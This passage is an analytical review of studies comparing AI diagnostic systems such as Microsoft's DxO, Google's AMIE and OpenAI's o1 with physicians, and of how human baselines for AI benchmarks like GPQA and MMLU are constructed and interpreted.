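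Asking a question can also replace an expensive test. In a case from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without DxO, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With DxO, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test completed the diagnosis for $795. The developers picked both examples to explain their system, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

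### The results in *Science*

In the preprint's best-known result, DxO with o3 reached about 80% accuracy, while physicians averaged 20%. The updated study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, used GPT-5 for its main tests. It also added a group of physicians who could look things up and a set of more ordinary patients.

On the journal's cases, DxO named the correct diagnosis 83.2% of the time. Physicians did so 22.3% of the time without reference materials and 36.1% with reference works and the internet, so looking things up closed nearly a quarter of the gap. For the preprint, the team had barred physicians from searching, partly because the journal's cases are online and someone might have found the answers. The precaution was sensible, but it made physicians look less accurate than they are at work.

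The figures for cost and accuracy, as Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, and 字母榜 report them, were:

| Who worked up the journal's cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference tools | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with DxO, no budget limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| GPT-5 with DxO, limited budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
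| GPT-5 with DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

Most of the lead over physicians comes from the language model rather than from DxO, as Antipov also points out. GPT-5 alone was almost 43 percentage points ahead of the physicians who had reference tools, and DxO added about four more, or 13 extra cases out of 304. This matters for judging whether the model has reached human level, because if DxO accounted for most of the lead, one could object that engineers had supplied the method and the model had only filled in the details. In the preprint, DxO helped weaker models more, which suggests that it supplies something that stronger models partly do unprompted.

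The panel makes a bigger difference to cost. GPT-5 alone spent the most of any participant in the table, almost twice as much as the physicians. Its high accuracy came partly from ordering many tests, a habit that would not have shown up if it had been given the complete case at the start. With the tightest budget, DxO spent less than a sixth as much as GPT-5 alone and was slightly more accurate. It made only 11 fewer correct diagnoses out of 304 with that budget than with no limit. So the expensive tests were mostly unnecessary, and the model could do without them once a procedure made it consider their price. It is debatable whether the model should get credit for restraint it showed only under instruction, though hospitals also use guidelines and approval forms to restrain doctors.

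The second set of cases came from 325 patients admitted through emergency departments. DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and physicians 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* describes these cases as more typical than the journal's. Physicians did better on them and DxO slightly worse, so the gap fell from 47 points to about 34. The gap is still large, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole result as a product of rare diseases that few doctors ever see. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the panel's contribution was limited on the emergency cases and that performance depended heavily on the underlying model.

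### How far the lead over physicians extends

In the preprint, the AI systems answered all 304 cases, while the physicians answered only the 56 most recent, which the developers had set aside until the system was finished. This difference probably does not explain the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Comparing results on only the shared cases would, if anything, have widened the gap.

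The physicians' working conditions are a more serious concern. The preprint's 21 participants had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four as hospital generalists. The best of them reached 41% accuracy. They were asked to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. A physician who wanted to get the diagnosis right would probably have taken longer, since a teaching hospital had considered these cases difficult enough for a conference.

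Such a physician would also have asked a colleague. Nori and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, since generalists refer difficult patients to specialists. They leave open whether it is fairer to compare AI with one physician or a whole hospital team. The study in *Science* also tested only physicians working alone, so it does not show that DxO is better than specialists or teams.

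The right comparison depends on the human standard in question. Testing GPT-5 against specialists would be necessary only to support a claim that it equals all of them combined. A single generalist with 12 years' experience is far above the well-educated standard in medicine, and GPT-5 beat such generalists at both collecting and interpreting information. There is little doubt that it meets the well-educated standard on this one kind of task.

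Another limitation is that none of the journal's cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, in which a system finds a disease that isn't there. A system that always suspected something rare and serious would not be penalised on the journal's cases. In a clinic where 90 out of 100 patients with headaches need only reassurance, it would be wrong about most of them and would send many for scans. The emergency cases only partly address this problem, since all those patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

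Antipov notes that the simulation also left out physical examination, patients who give incomplete answers and the reading of scans. All 15 authors work for Microsoft and own its shares, and no outside group has reproduced the results. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied the emergency cases used to test o1.

### Consultations with actors

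The Gatekeeper is easier to question than most patients because it answers in clinical language, never forgets and stays on the subject. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested Google's diagnostic system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in conditions closer to a real consultation. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor playing the patient discussed the same complaint by text chat with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which.

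AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including some related to politeness and empathy. This is evidence that language models can diagnose even when the facts aren't given in medical vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about bedside manner, because doctors rarely consult by typing to a stranger, whereas language models work mainly through text. The actors' scripts also gave them a definite illness and a consistent story, which real patients often lack. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

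### Correct diagnoses, poor lists

Other tests have found weaknesses that a high rate of correct diagnoses can hide. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested recent models at several stages of clinical reasoning. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing differential diagnoses.

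This result doesn't necessarily contradict the o1 study, in which o1-preview's lists beat physicians' lists by a wide margin, because the two studies scored answers differently. In the o1 study, a list earned full marks if it contained the correct diagnosis, whatever else was on it. Rao and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is normally the average of the share of right options selected and the share of wrong options rejected.

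Suppose four of 12 candidate conditions belong on the list. A model selects the disease the patient turns out to have, one other that belongs and one that does not. It has found two of the four right options (50%) and rejected seven of the eight wrong ones (87.5%), so its balanced accuracy is about 69%. The same list would have received a perfect score in the o1 study. So would a list of all 12, although its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

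An incomplete list can leave out the dangerous conditions that Panthagani wanted emergency doctors to consider. o1-preview also had no significant advantage over physicians on the "cannot-miss" diagnoses. The two findings suggest that models are better at identifying the most likely disease than at covering the alternatives. But a differential is made early in a case, when there is less information, so anyone would normally score somewhat lower on it than on the final diagnosis. Physicians' scores on the same questions would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

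The study's overall score, called PrIME-LLM, needs some care. It plots a model's balanced accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning as the corners of a five-sided shape, and measures the area of that shape as a fraction of the largest possible one. With equally spaced axes and scores r₁ to r₅ between 0 and 1, the fraction is

(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

A model that scored 0.9 in four areas and 0.5 in differential diagnosis would get a total of 0.67, although its average is 0.82. A model that scored 0.82 in all five areas would also get 0.67. The formula lowers every total because it multiplies scores together, and it hardly distinguishes an even performance from an uneven one. The separate scores for each area are therefore more informative than the total.

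### Judging a single new finding

Script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, tests a smaller step, which is judging how far one new fact should change a doctor's mind. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding affects the likelihood of the diagnosis on a five-point scale, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Some questions propose a test or treatment instead, and the test-taker rates how much more or less appropriate the finding makes it.

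There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and each response earns credit equal to the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular response. As an invented example, take a man with sudden shortness of breath. The idea is a blood clot in the lung, and the new finding is a slightly swollen calf. Fifteen panel members vote:

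| Response | Panel votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2, much more likely | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| +1, somewhat more likely | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| 0, no change | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| −1 or −2, less likely | 0 | 0 |

Someone who chooses +2 has moved in the right direction but overreacted, and gets half credit. A perfect score would require agreeing with the majority every time. The panel members don't do this, and their average credit on this question is about 0.74. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were wrong.

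*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested ten language models on 750 of these questions, drawn from ten test sets in several specialties and countries, and compared their results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The highest-scoring model was o3, at 67.8%, followed by the older GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models equalled or beat the students on several test sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

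The reasoning models chose +2 and −2 too often and seldom chose 0, which means they overreacted to findings and had trouble accepting that a finding was irrelevant. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model but came second, which suggests that training a model to write out long chains of steps may not help with this skill. A model that tries to explain why a fact matters can usually find some reason. o1-preview's estimate for urinary infection after a positive test was a similar overreaction.

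These results are hard to interpret because the marking rewards agreement with doctors. If a panel shares a mistaken habit, a model that avoids it loses credit, and the practitioners' probability estimates in the o1 study show that doctors do share such mistakes. The scale also favours caution. In the example above, an answer that avoided the extremes would score at least 0.375 unless it got the direction wrong, so part of the models' deficit may come from how they use a five-point scale. Telling a model how the test awards credit, or showing it a few marked examples, would help distinguish a habit of choosing extreme answers from bad judgement.

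o3 was worse than attending physicians at judging single findings, but in Microsoft's preprint, o3 without DxO diagnosed 78.6% of the cases, against 19.9% for physicians. The two comparisons used different physicians, and those in the preprint were generalists facing cases from every specialty. The results may also differ because SDBench allows any number of tests, and a decisive one, such as a biopsy, can correct a string of earlier misjudgements. o3 spent $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. A system that overreacts to each finding and orders more tests until one settles the diagnosis would combine high accuracy and high cost with poor judgement of single findings. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by recording the model's probabilities after every reply from the Gatekeeper and comparing them with a panel's.

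### Choosing between treatments

Physicians often respond to language models' diagnostic results by arguing that naming the disease is the easier part. They say doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, such as whether to prescribe a blood thinner to prevent a stroke in a patient who falls often and might bleed. That decision depends on the risks of stroke and bleeding, how the patient feels about each, and whether she will take the tablets.

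The script concordance results give this view some support, since the format includes questions about treatment and senior doctors did better than the models overall. But o1-preview far outscored physicians on cases that required complete management plans, which is evidence against it, although a plan could earn many of the points without a choice between two mutually exclusive options.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025) provides a somewhat better test. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each covering several visits by a patient-actor. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the physicians' and its choices of treatments and tests more precise. However, AMIE could consult clinical guidelines, and the researchers had designed the scenarios around them, so the study favoured decisions on which guidelines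 give clear advice. The patient who needs a blood thinner but keeps falling is a harder kind of case, because the guidelines for her two problems conflict.

The claim that doctors weigh treatments better is therefore plausible for conflicts of that kind and doubtful for routine care. It also concerns older models, since all three studies used systems from 2024 or early 2025. The study in *Science* used GPT-5, which is newer, but did not assess treatment. A direct test of the models of late 2026 would present cases with two defensible treatments, state the patient's wishes and change one fact at a time, such as her kidney function or her fear of surgery. A model with good judgement would change its recommendation when the new fact warranted it and keep it when the fact was irrelevant.

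## Whether high scores on cases lead to better care

When o1 and DxO outscored physicians, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. External validity is the extent to which a test result holds in the setting the test is meant to represent. It differs from construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A set of written cases could accurately measure the ability to diagnose from written cases and still be a poor guide to results in a clinic, where patients forget things, doctors ignore advice and most illnesses pass regardless of treatment.

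Reports about medical AI often treat three questions as one: how accurate a model is by itself, how well a clinician does with its help, and how well a patient does with its help. The answers can differ a lot. A model that scores 95% alone is little use to a patient who leaves out the main symptom. A mediocre model could still help a doctor if it made different mistakes from hers.

### Physicians with a model at hand

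In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone on the landmark cases that o1 later answered. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

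GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians, at 92%, but access to it barely improved their scores. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Goh's group published a second trial, on management decisions, in 2025. Its preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes 92 physicians working through the five management cases that o1 also answered later. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 may have helped more here than with diagnosis because of how the answers were marked. A physician could earn points by adding the model's suggestions to her own plan, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means giving up the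 one she has.

Two studies from 2026 used newer models, but not that year's frontier models. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested RaDaR, a reasoning model small enough to run inside a hospital. The study randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five rare-disease cases using either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, and 76 finished. The RaDaR group got 49.4% right and the internet-only group 28.0%, in about the same time per case.

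That is a much larger gain than GPT-4 gave Goh's physicians, but the two trials differed in both the model and the physicians' starting point. Without any help, both groups in the RaDaR trial had diagnosed fewer than 14% of cases correctly, so they probably had few firm opinions to defend. But when physicians with RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. Doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis are less likely to order the test that would correct it.

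*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors decide whether to take advice. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system that combines a language model with a search of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No control group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so a little of the gain may have come from thinking again.

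Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The citations swayed them. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 23 times out of 25 if no citation seemed to support CORA, but only 8 times out of 23 if one did. The published rates imply that CORA alone was right on about 87% of the questions that three doctors had rated. The doctors using it therefore scored somewhat lower than CORA alone, as in Goh's first trial, but the gap was far smaller.

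### A checking tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something looks wrong. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that an earlier study by OpenAI and Penda, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. That study didn't settle whether patients were healthier as a result, though fewer errors should help.

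In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Their main analysis covered 9,347 patients, whom they followed for 14 days. "Treatment failure" meant a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

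The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
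| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

AI Consult clearly improved the notes. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. Some of the improvement could be in the writing rather than the care, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The trial found no difference in prescribing for fever or malaria.

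The effect on patients is uncertain. The raw count of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool, at 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) against 94 of 4,654 (2.0%), but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The raw and adjusted results likely differ because the two groups of officers saw different shares of the patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where officers with the tool saw most of the patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily mistake for a fall in the number of patients whose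 treatment failed.

The team estimated that the tool's true effect lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. It had designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. When officers worked without AI, about 98% of patients recovered with no recorded failure, so even a flawless tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

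Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 71.6%. Agweyu and colleagues say they measured effectiveness, the benefit under ordinary working conditions, rather than efficacy, the benefit if everyone used the tool as intended. Effectiveness is the relevant measure for a hospital deciding whether to buy AI Consult, but the panel's ratings are more informative about how good GPT-4o's advice was.

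### Members of the public

Patients know less medicine than clinical officers, and they have no notes for a model to check. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and others ran a randomised study of nearly 1,300 online participants. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a language model (GPT-4o or one of two others from 2024), while a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

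*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models given medical scenarios directly identified relevant conditions about 95% of the time, while people using the same models did so only about a third of the time. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the people using the models made no better decisions than the control group.

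Participants often left out important details because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models could give very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Their replies also mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart. According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), the researchers closely read 30 of the conversations and found incomplete accounts from users and misleading statements from models.

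The participants were acting out someone else's illness, which may have made the task harder or easier. A real patient feels the pain and can describe it without looking anything up, but has no written summary of the important details. If people omitted facts that were on the page in front of them, they seem unlikely to reliably volunteer such facts about themselves.

### Studies with real patients

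In a study by Breda and colleagues at Google, 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version answered whatever the user wrote, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before offering up to five possible diagnoses.

All four interviewers were more likely than the ordinary chatbot to list the diagnosis that participants reported having received from a clinician, either at the start of the study or two weeks later. The two that worked from standard medical history questions listed it 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions listed it 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The interviewers and the chatbot used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from who led the conversation. This supports the idea that the low scores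 in the Oxford study were partly due to how people and models exchanged information.

The team also showed 517 of the conversations to clinicians and asked for their own lists. The model's lists were significantly more accurate. But the clinicians could only read an interview conducted by a model, and couldn't ask questions or look at the patient. Like o1's lead on emergency notes, the result is therefore about interpreting a written record. The correct answers came from what participants reported, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 reported a diagnosis.

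AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, has also moved from tests with actors to tests with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Two of the researchers, Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman, had also worked on the o1 study. The results have since appeared in The Lancet, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

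A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or became distressed, but none had to. According to the preprint, supervisors clarified or corrected something three times, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number at up to six.

Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 88 of them and put it first for 55. Physicians who didn't know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' own clinicians. They rated the clinicians' management plans as more practical and more cost-effective, but found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness.

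This is good evidence that a model can take a useful history from a real person, but weaker evidence of how AMIE compares with the clinicians. The clinicians could examine the patient, which AMIE could not. They had also received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the visit, which may have improved their own diagnoses. And 52 of the 98 final diagnoses were based on a clinician's judgement, without a confirming test.

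The patients were also a fairly manageable group. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. Every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it improved their health. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial that could provide one.

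### What the trials reveal about a model's reasoning

A poor result when a person uses a model does not show that the model reasons poorly. In the Oxford study, the same models did very well when they received the whole scenario. The failure arose somewhere between the participant's first message and her final decision. The Fitbit study suggests that better instructions might have prevented some of it.

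The users are only partly to blame, though. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, and a competent doctor asks. Drawing out missing symptoms is part of the skill that "physician level" refers to, and a chatbot that answers a vague question without asking anything has not shown that skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash could interview people quite well when instructed to, so at least that model had the ability, but ordinary chats did not elicit it.

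Good results from a clinician and a model working together can overstate the model's ability, because useful help may take very little intelligence. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. The alert may have changed the boy's life, but a simple program that compared his heart rate with the normal range for his age could have raised it too. Even if the Penda trial had found a large drop in treatment failures, that alone would not have shown that GPT-4o reasons like a doctor.

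Patient outcomes also depend on whether the pharmacy has the drug, whether the patient takes it and whether the illness would have gone away anyway. Outcomes are therefore the right measure for deciding whether to use a tool, but only a rough measure of how well it reasons.

A more informative experiment would test separately how well a model questions patients and how well it interprets their answers. Physicians and a model would each interview the same patients, and then both would diagnose from both sets of transcripts. If the model did well with the physicians' transcripts but badly with its own, it would be weak at asking questions. If it did equally badly with both while the physicians did well, it would be weak at reasoning about the answers.

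## The people whose scores define human level

o1 outscored two internists on emergency notes, but another pair might have scored several points higher or lower. Like any measurement, a human baseline has errors. It depends on who took the test, how many people took it, how much they were paid, how long they had, whether they could look things up, and how researchers combined their answers into one number.

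A 2025 paper led by Kevin Wei reviewed how AI researchers produce these baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults it found: samples were often small or chosen for convenience, people and models sometimes answered different questions, and studies often gave no estimate of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that the people in AI studies are commonly graduate students, the researchers' collaborators or crowd workers.

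Small samples and convenience samples cause different errors. Suppose people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of ten people could be six points too high or too low, while the average of 1,000 people would probably be within one point. But if all 1,000 were graduate students, their average would be a precise estimate for graduate students and a poor one for adults in general.

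Readers often can't check for either error. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. In the other 48, readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds per question or an hour.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' knowledge of chemical and biological hazards, recommends that developers state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Its companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports were inconsistent in providing many of the recommended details.

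*SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, describes its human participants more fully than some other benchmarks do. It recruited specialists separately from those who had helped to build the test and matched them to questions in their own fields. They answered once unaided and again with the background information that models also received. Of the specialists, 74.4% held doctorates and 17.9% specialised in physics. These percentages fit a group of 39 people, which would include only seven physicists, so even this careful baseline may rest on too few people in some fields.

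### One score, several verdicts

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that "superhuman" on a benchmark often means only that a model beat the average human accuracy. Summarising the same people's scores differently can lead to the opposite conclusion. For example, if people average 70 on a hypothetical 100-question test, with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 80 beats the average but trails anyone who scored above 80.

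| Human baseline | Score | The model, at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 70 | Above |
| Lowest score in the top tenth | 83 | Below |
| Majority vote of three people | 78 | Above |
| Majority vote of five people | 84 | Below |

The figure for the top tenth assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The voting figure assumes that each person has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Real people share misconceptions, so voting helps them less than this. Still, adding two people to the panel was enough to reverse the result.

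The human baseline in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test made of questions with several correct answers, is the score of a typical single crowd worker. The test's developers paid workers $0.84 per question, collected nine answers to each, and drew one valid answer at random to serve as the human answer. A majority vote would probably have set a higher standard with the same data.

Developers can pool a model's answers too. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 11.1 of 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, when it answered each problem once, as students do. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 12.5, and using a trained scoring program to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 13.9. OpenAI said this last score would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country.

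OpenAI also entered a version of o1 trained for programming contests in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contestants' rules, with 50 submissions per problem, it ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold medal threshold. OpenAI disclosed these conditions, so readers can choose which result suits their question. A single attempt under contest rules is the fairest comparison with one educated person.

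### The experts behind GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), published in 2023, is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Its developers aimed to write questions that a web search won't answer. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and offered bonuses for correct answers.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a score of 65% for experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field, or 74% after adjusting for errors they later recognised. The "skilled non-experts" scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average. These non-experts were specialists in other sciences, so they were better educated than most graduates.

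Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If someone knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%.

Most reported results come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the 448 questions, chosen mainly because both experts who checked them answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Some questions were included even though one expert first answered wrongly and then recognised the mistake. The GPQA paper reports that the original experts scored about 81% on Diamond, but the selection inflated this figure because it favoured questions they had got right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing firm, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 65%, but that is their score on the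 full test.

A proper baseline for Diamond needs new experts, and OpenAI recruited some with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report reposted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, attributes a human score of 69.7% to the original GPQA paper, but the number is almost certainly OpenAI's.

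The new experts scored about 11 points lower than the original ones on the same questions, and the way the developers chose the questions could explain much of the gap. If all the questions were equally hard and each expert had a 65% chance on each, two experts would both be right on 42% of them. A third expert would still score about 65% on those questions, because they would be no easier than the rest. OpenAI's experts scored only slightly higher than that, though they may also have differed from the first group in skill or effort.

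o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond with one answer per question and 78.0% with a majority vote of 64. The lead over OpenAI's experts was therefore about eight points, or 15 questions. With only 198 questions, the margin of error on o1's score is about six points either way. The experts' score has a margin too, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give it, or state how many experts took part, how long they had or what they earned. o1 was probably ahead of these experts, though not by much, and it was slightly behind the original experts' inflated 81%.

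o1's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores by subject, we cannot tell whether o1 beat the chemists or scored below them and made up the difference in physics. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

Recent models have a much larger lead. The highest score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Exaggeration by developers is unlikely to explain high scores on this test, because Artificial Analysis runs it independently. The research group Epoch AI also found no significant differences between developers' own GPQA results and those from its runs.

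Test conditions affect a model's score as much as a person's. In the December 2025 runs that UK Government BEIS reports, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in 70 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in about two minutes. GPT-5.1 probably used little or no step-by-step reasoning in that run. Compared with the experts' score, its result would have made it look slightly worse than a person with a PhD.

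How a test presents its questions can also distort the human score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the interface always listed the correct GPQA Diamond answer first. Participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests that shuffled the options. The paper treats the difference as a bias towards the first option. But since the first option was always correct on GPQA Diamond, 38.2% was also the participants' accuracy, and their knowledge can't be separated from what they gained by noticing the pattern.

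### Expert scores that nobody achieved

The widely quoted expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is an estimate, and no group of experts took the test to produce it. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams that supplied some of the questions, and educated guesses where those scores weren't available. Crowd workers without specialist training did take the test and scored 34.5%.

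o1 scored 90.8% on MMLU, one point above the expert estimate. An estimate that rests partly on guesses can't support a distinction that fine. The estimate also combines high scorers from dozens of fields, such as law, medicine and physics, so it describes all specialists combined. A single well-educated adult would score far lower. That o1 was level with the estimate is strong evidence that it knew more academic facts than any one graduate, and weak evidence about whether it was better than the specialists in each subject.

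Medical licensing examinations use a different reference point, the pass mark, which is the lowest score that examiners accept as competent. On the United States Medical Licensing Examination, it is roughly 60%. Since most candidates pass, the median candidate scores above the pass mark, and a model that just passes would rank near the bottom of a class of future doctors.

Google's medical models exceeded several of these reference points in turn. Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on a set of licensing-style questions in 2022, enough to pass but possibly below the median student. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% in 2023, about level with the 95th percentile of human candidates, which the MMLU paper put at 87%. Med-Gemini scored 91.1% in 2024. All three scores were high enough to pass, but only the later two suggest performance well above a typical candidate's. These comparisons are rough because the practice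 questions are not the same as a live examination.

Humanity's Last Exam has no human average or pass mark. Specialists around the world wrote its 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and no person or group has sat the whole test. Each question's author knew the answer, so the authors together would score close to 100%, apart from errors in the answer key. The combined knowledge of all these specialists is the highest of the four standards.

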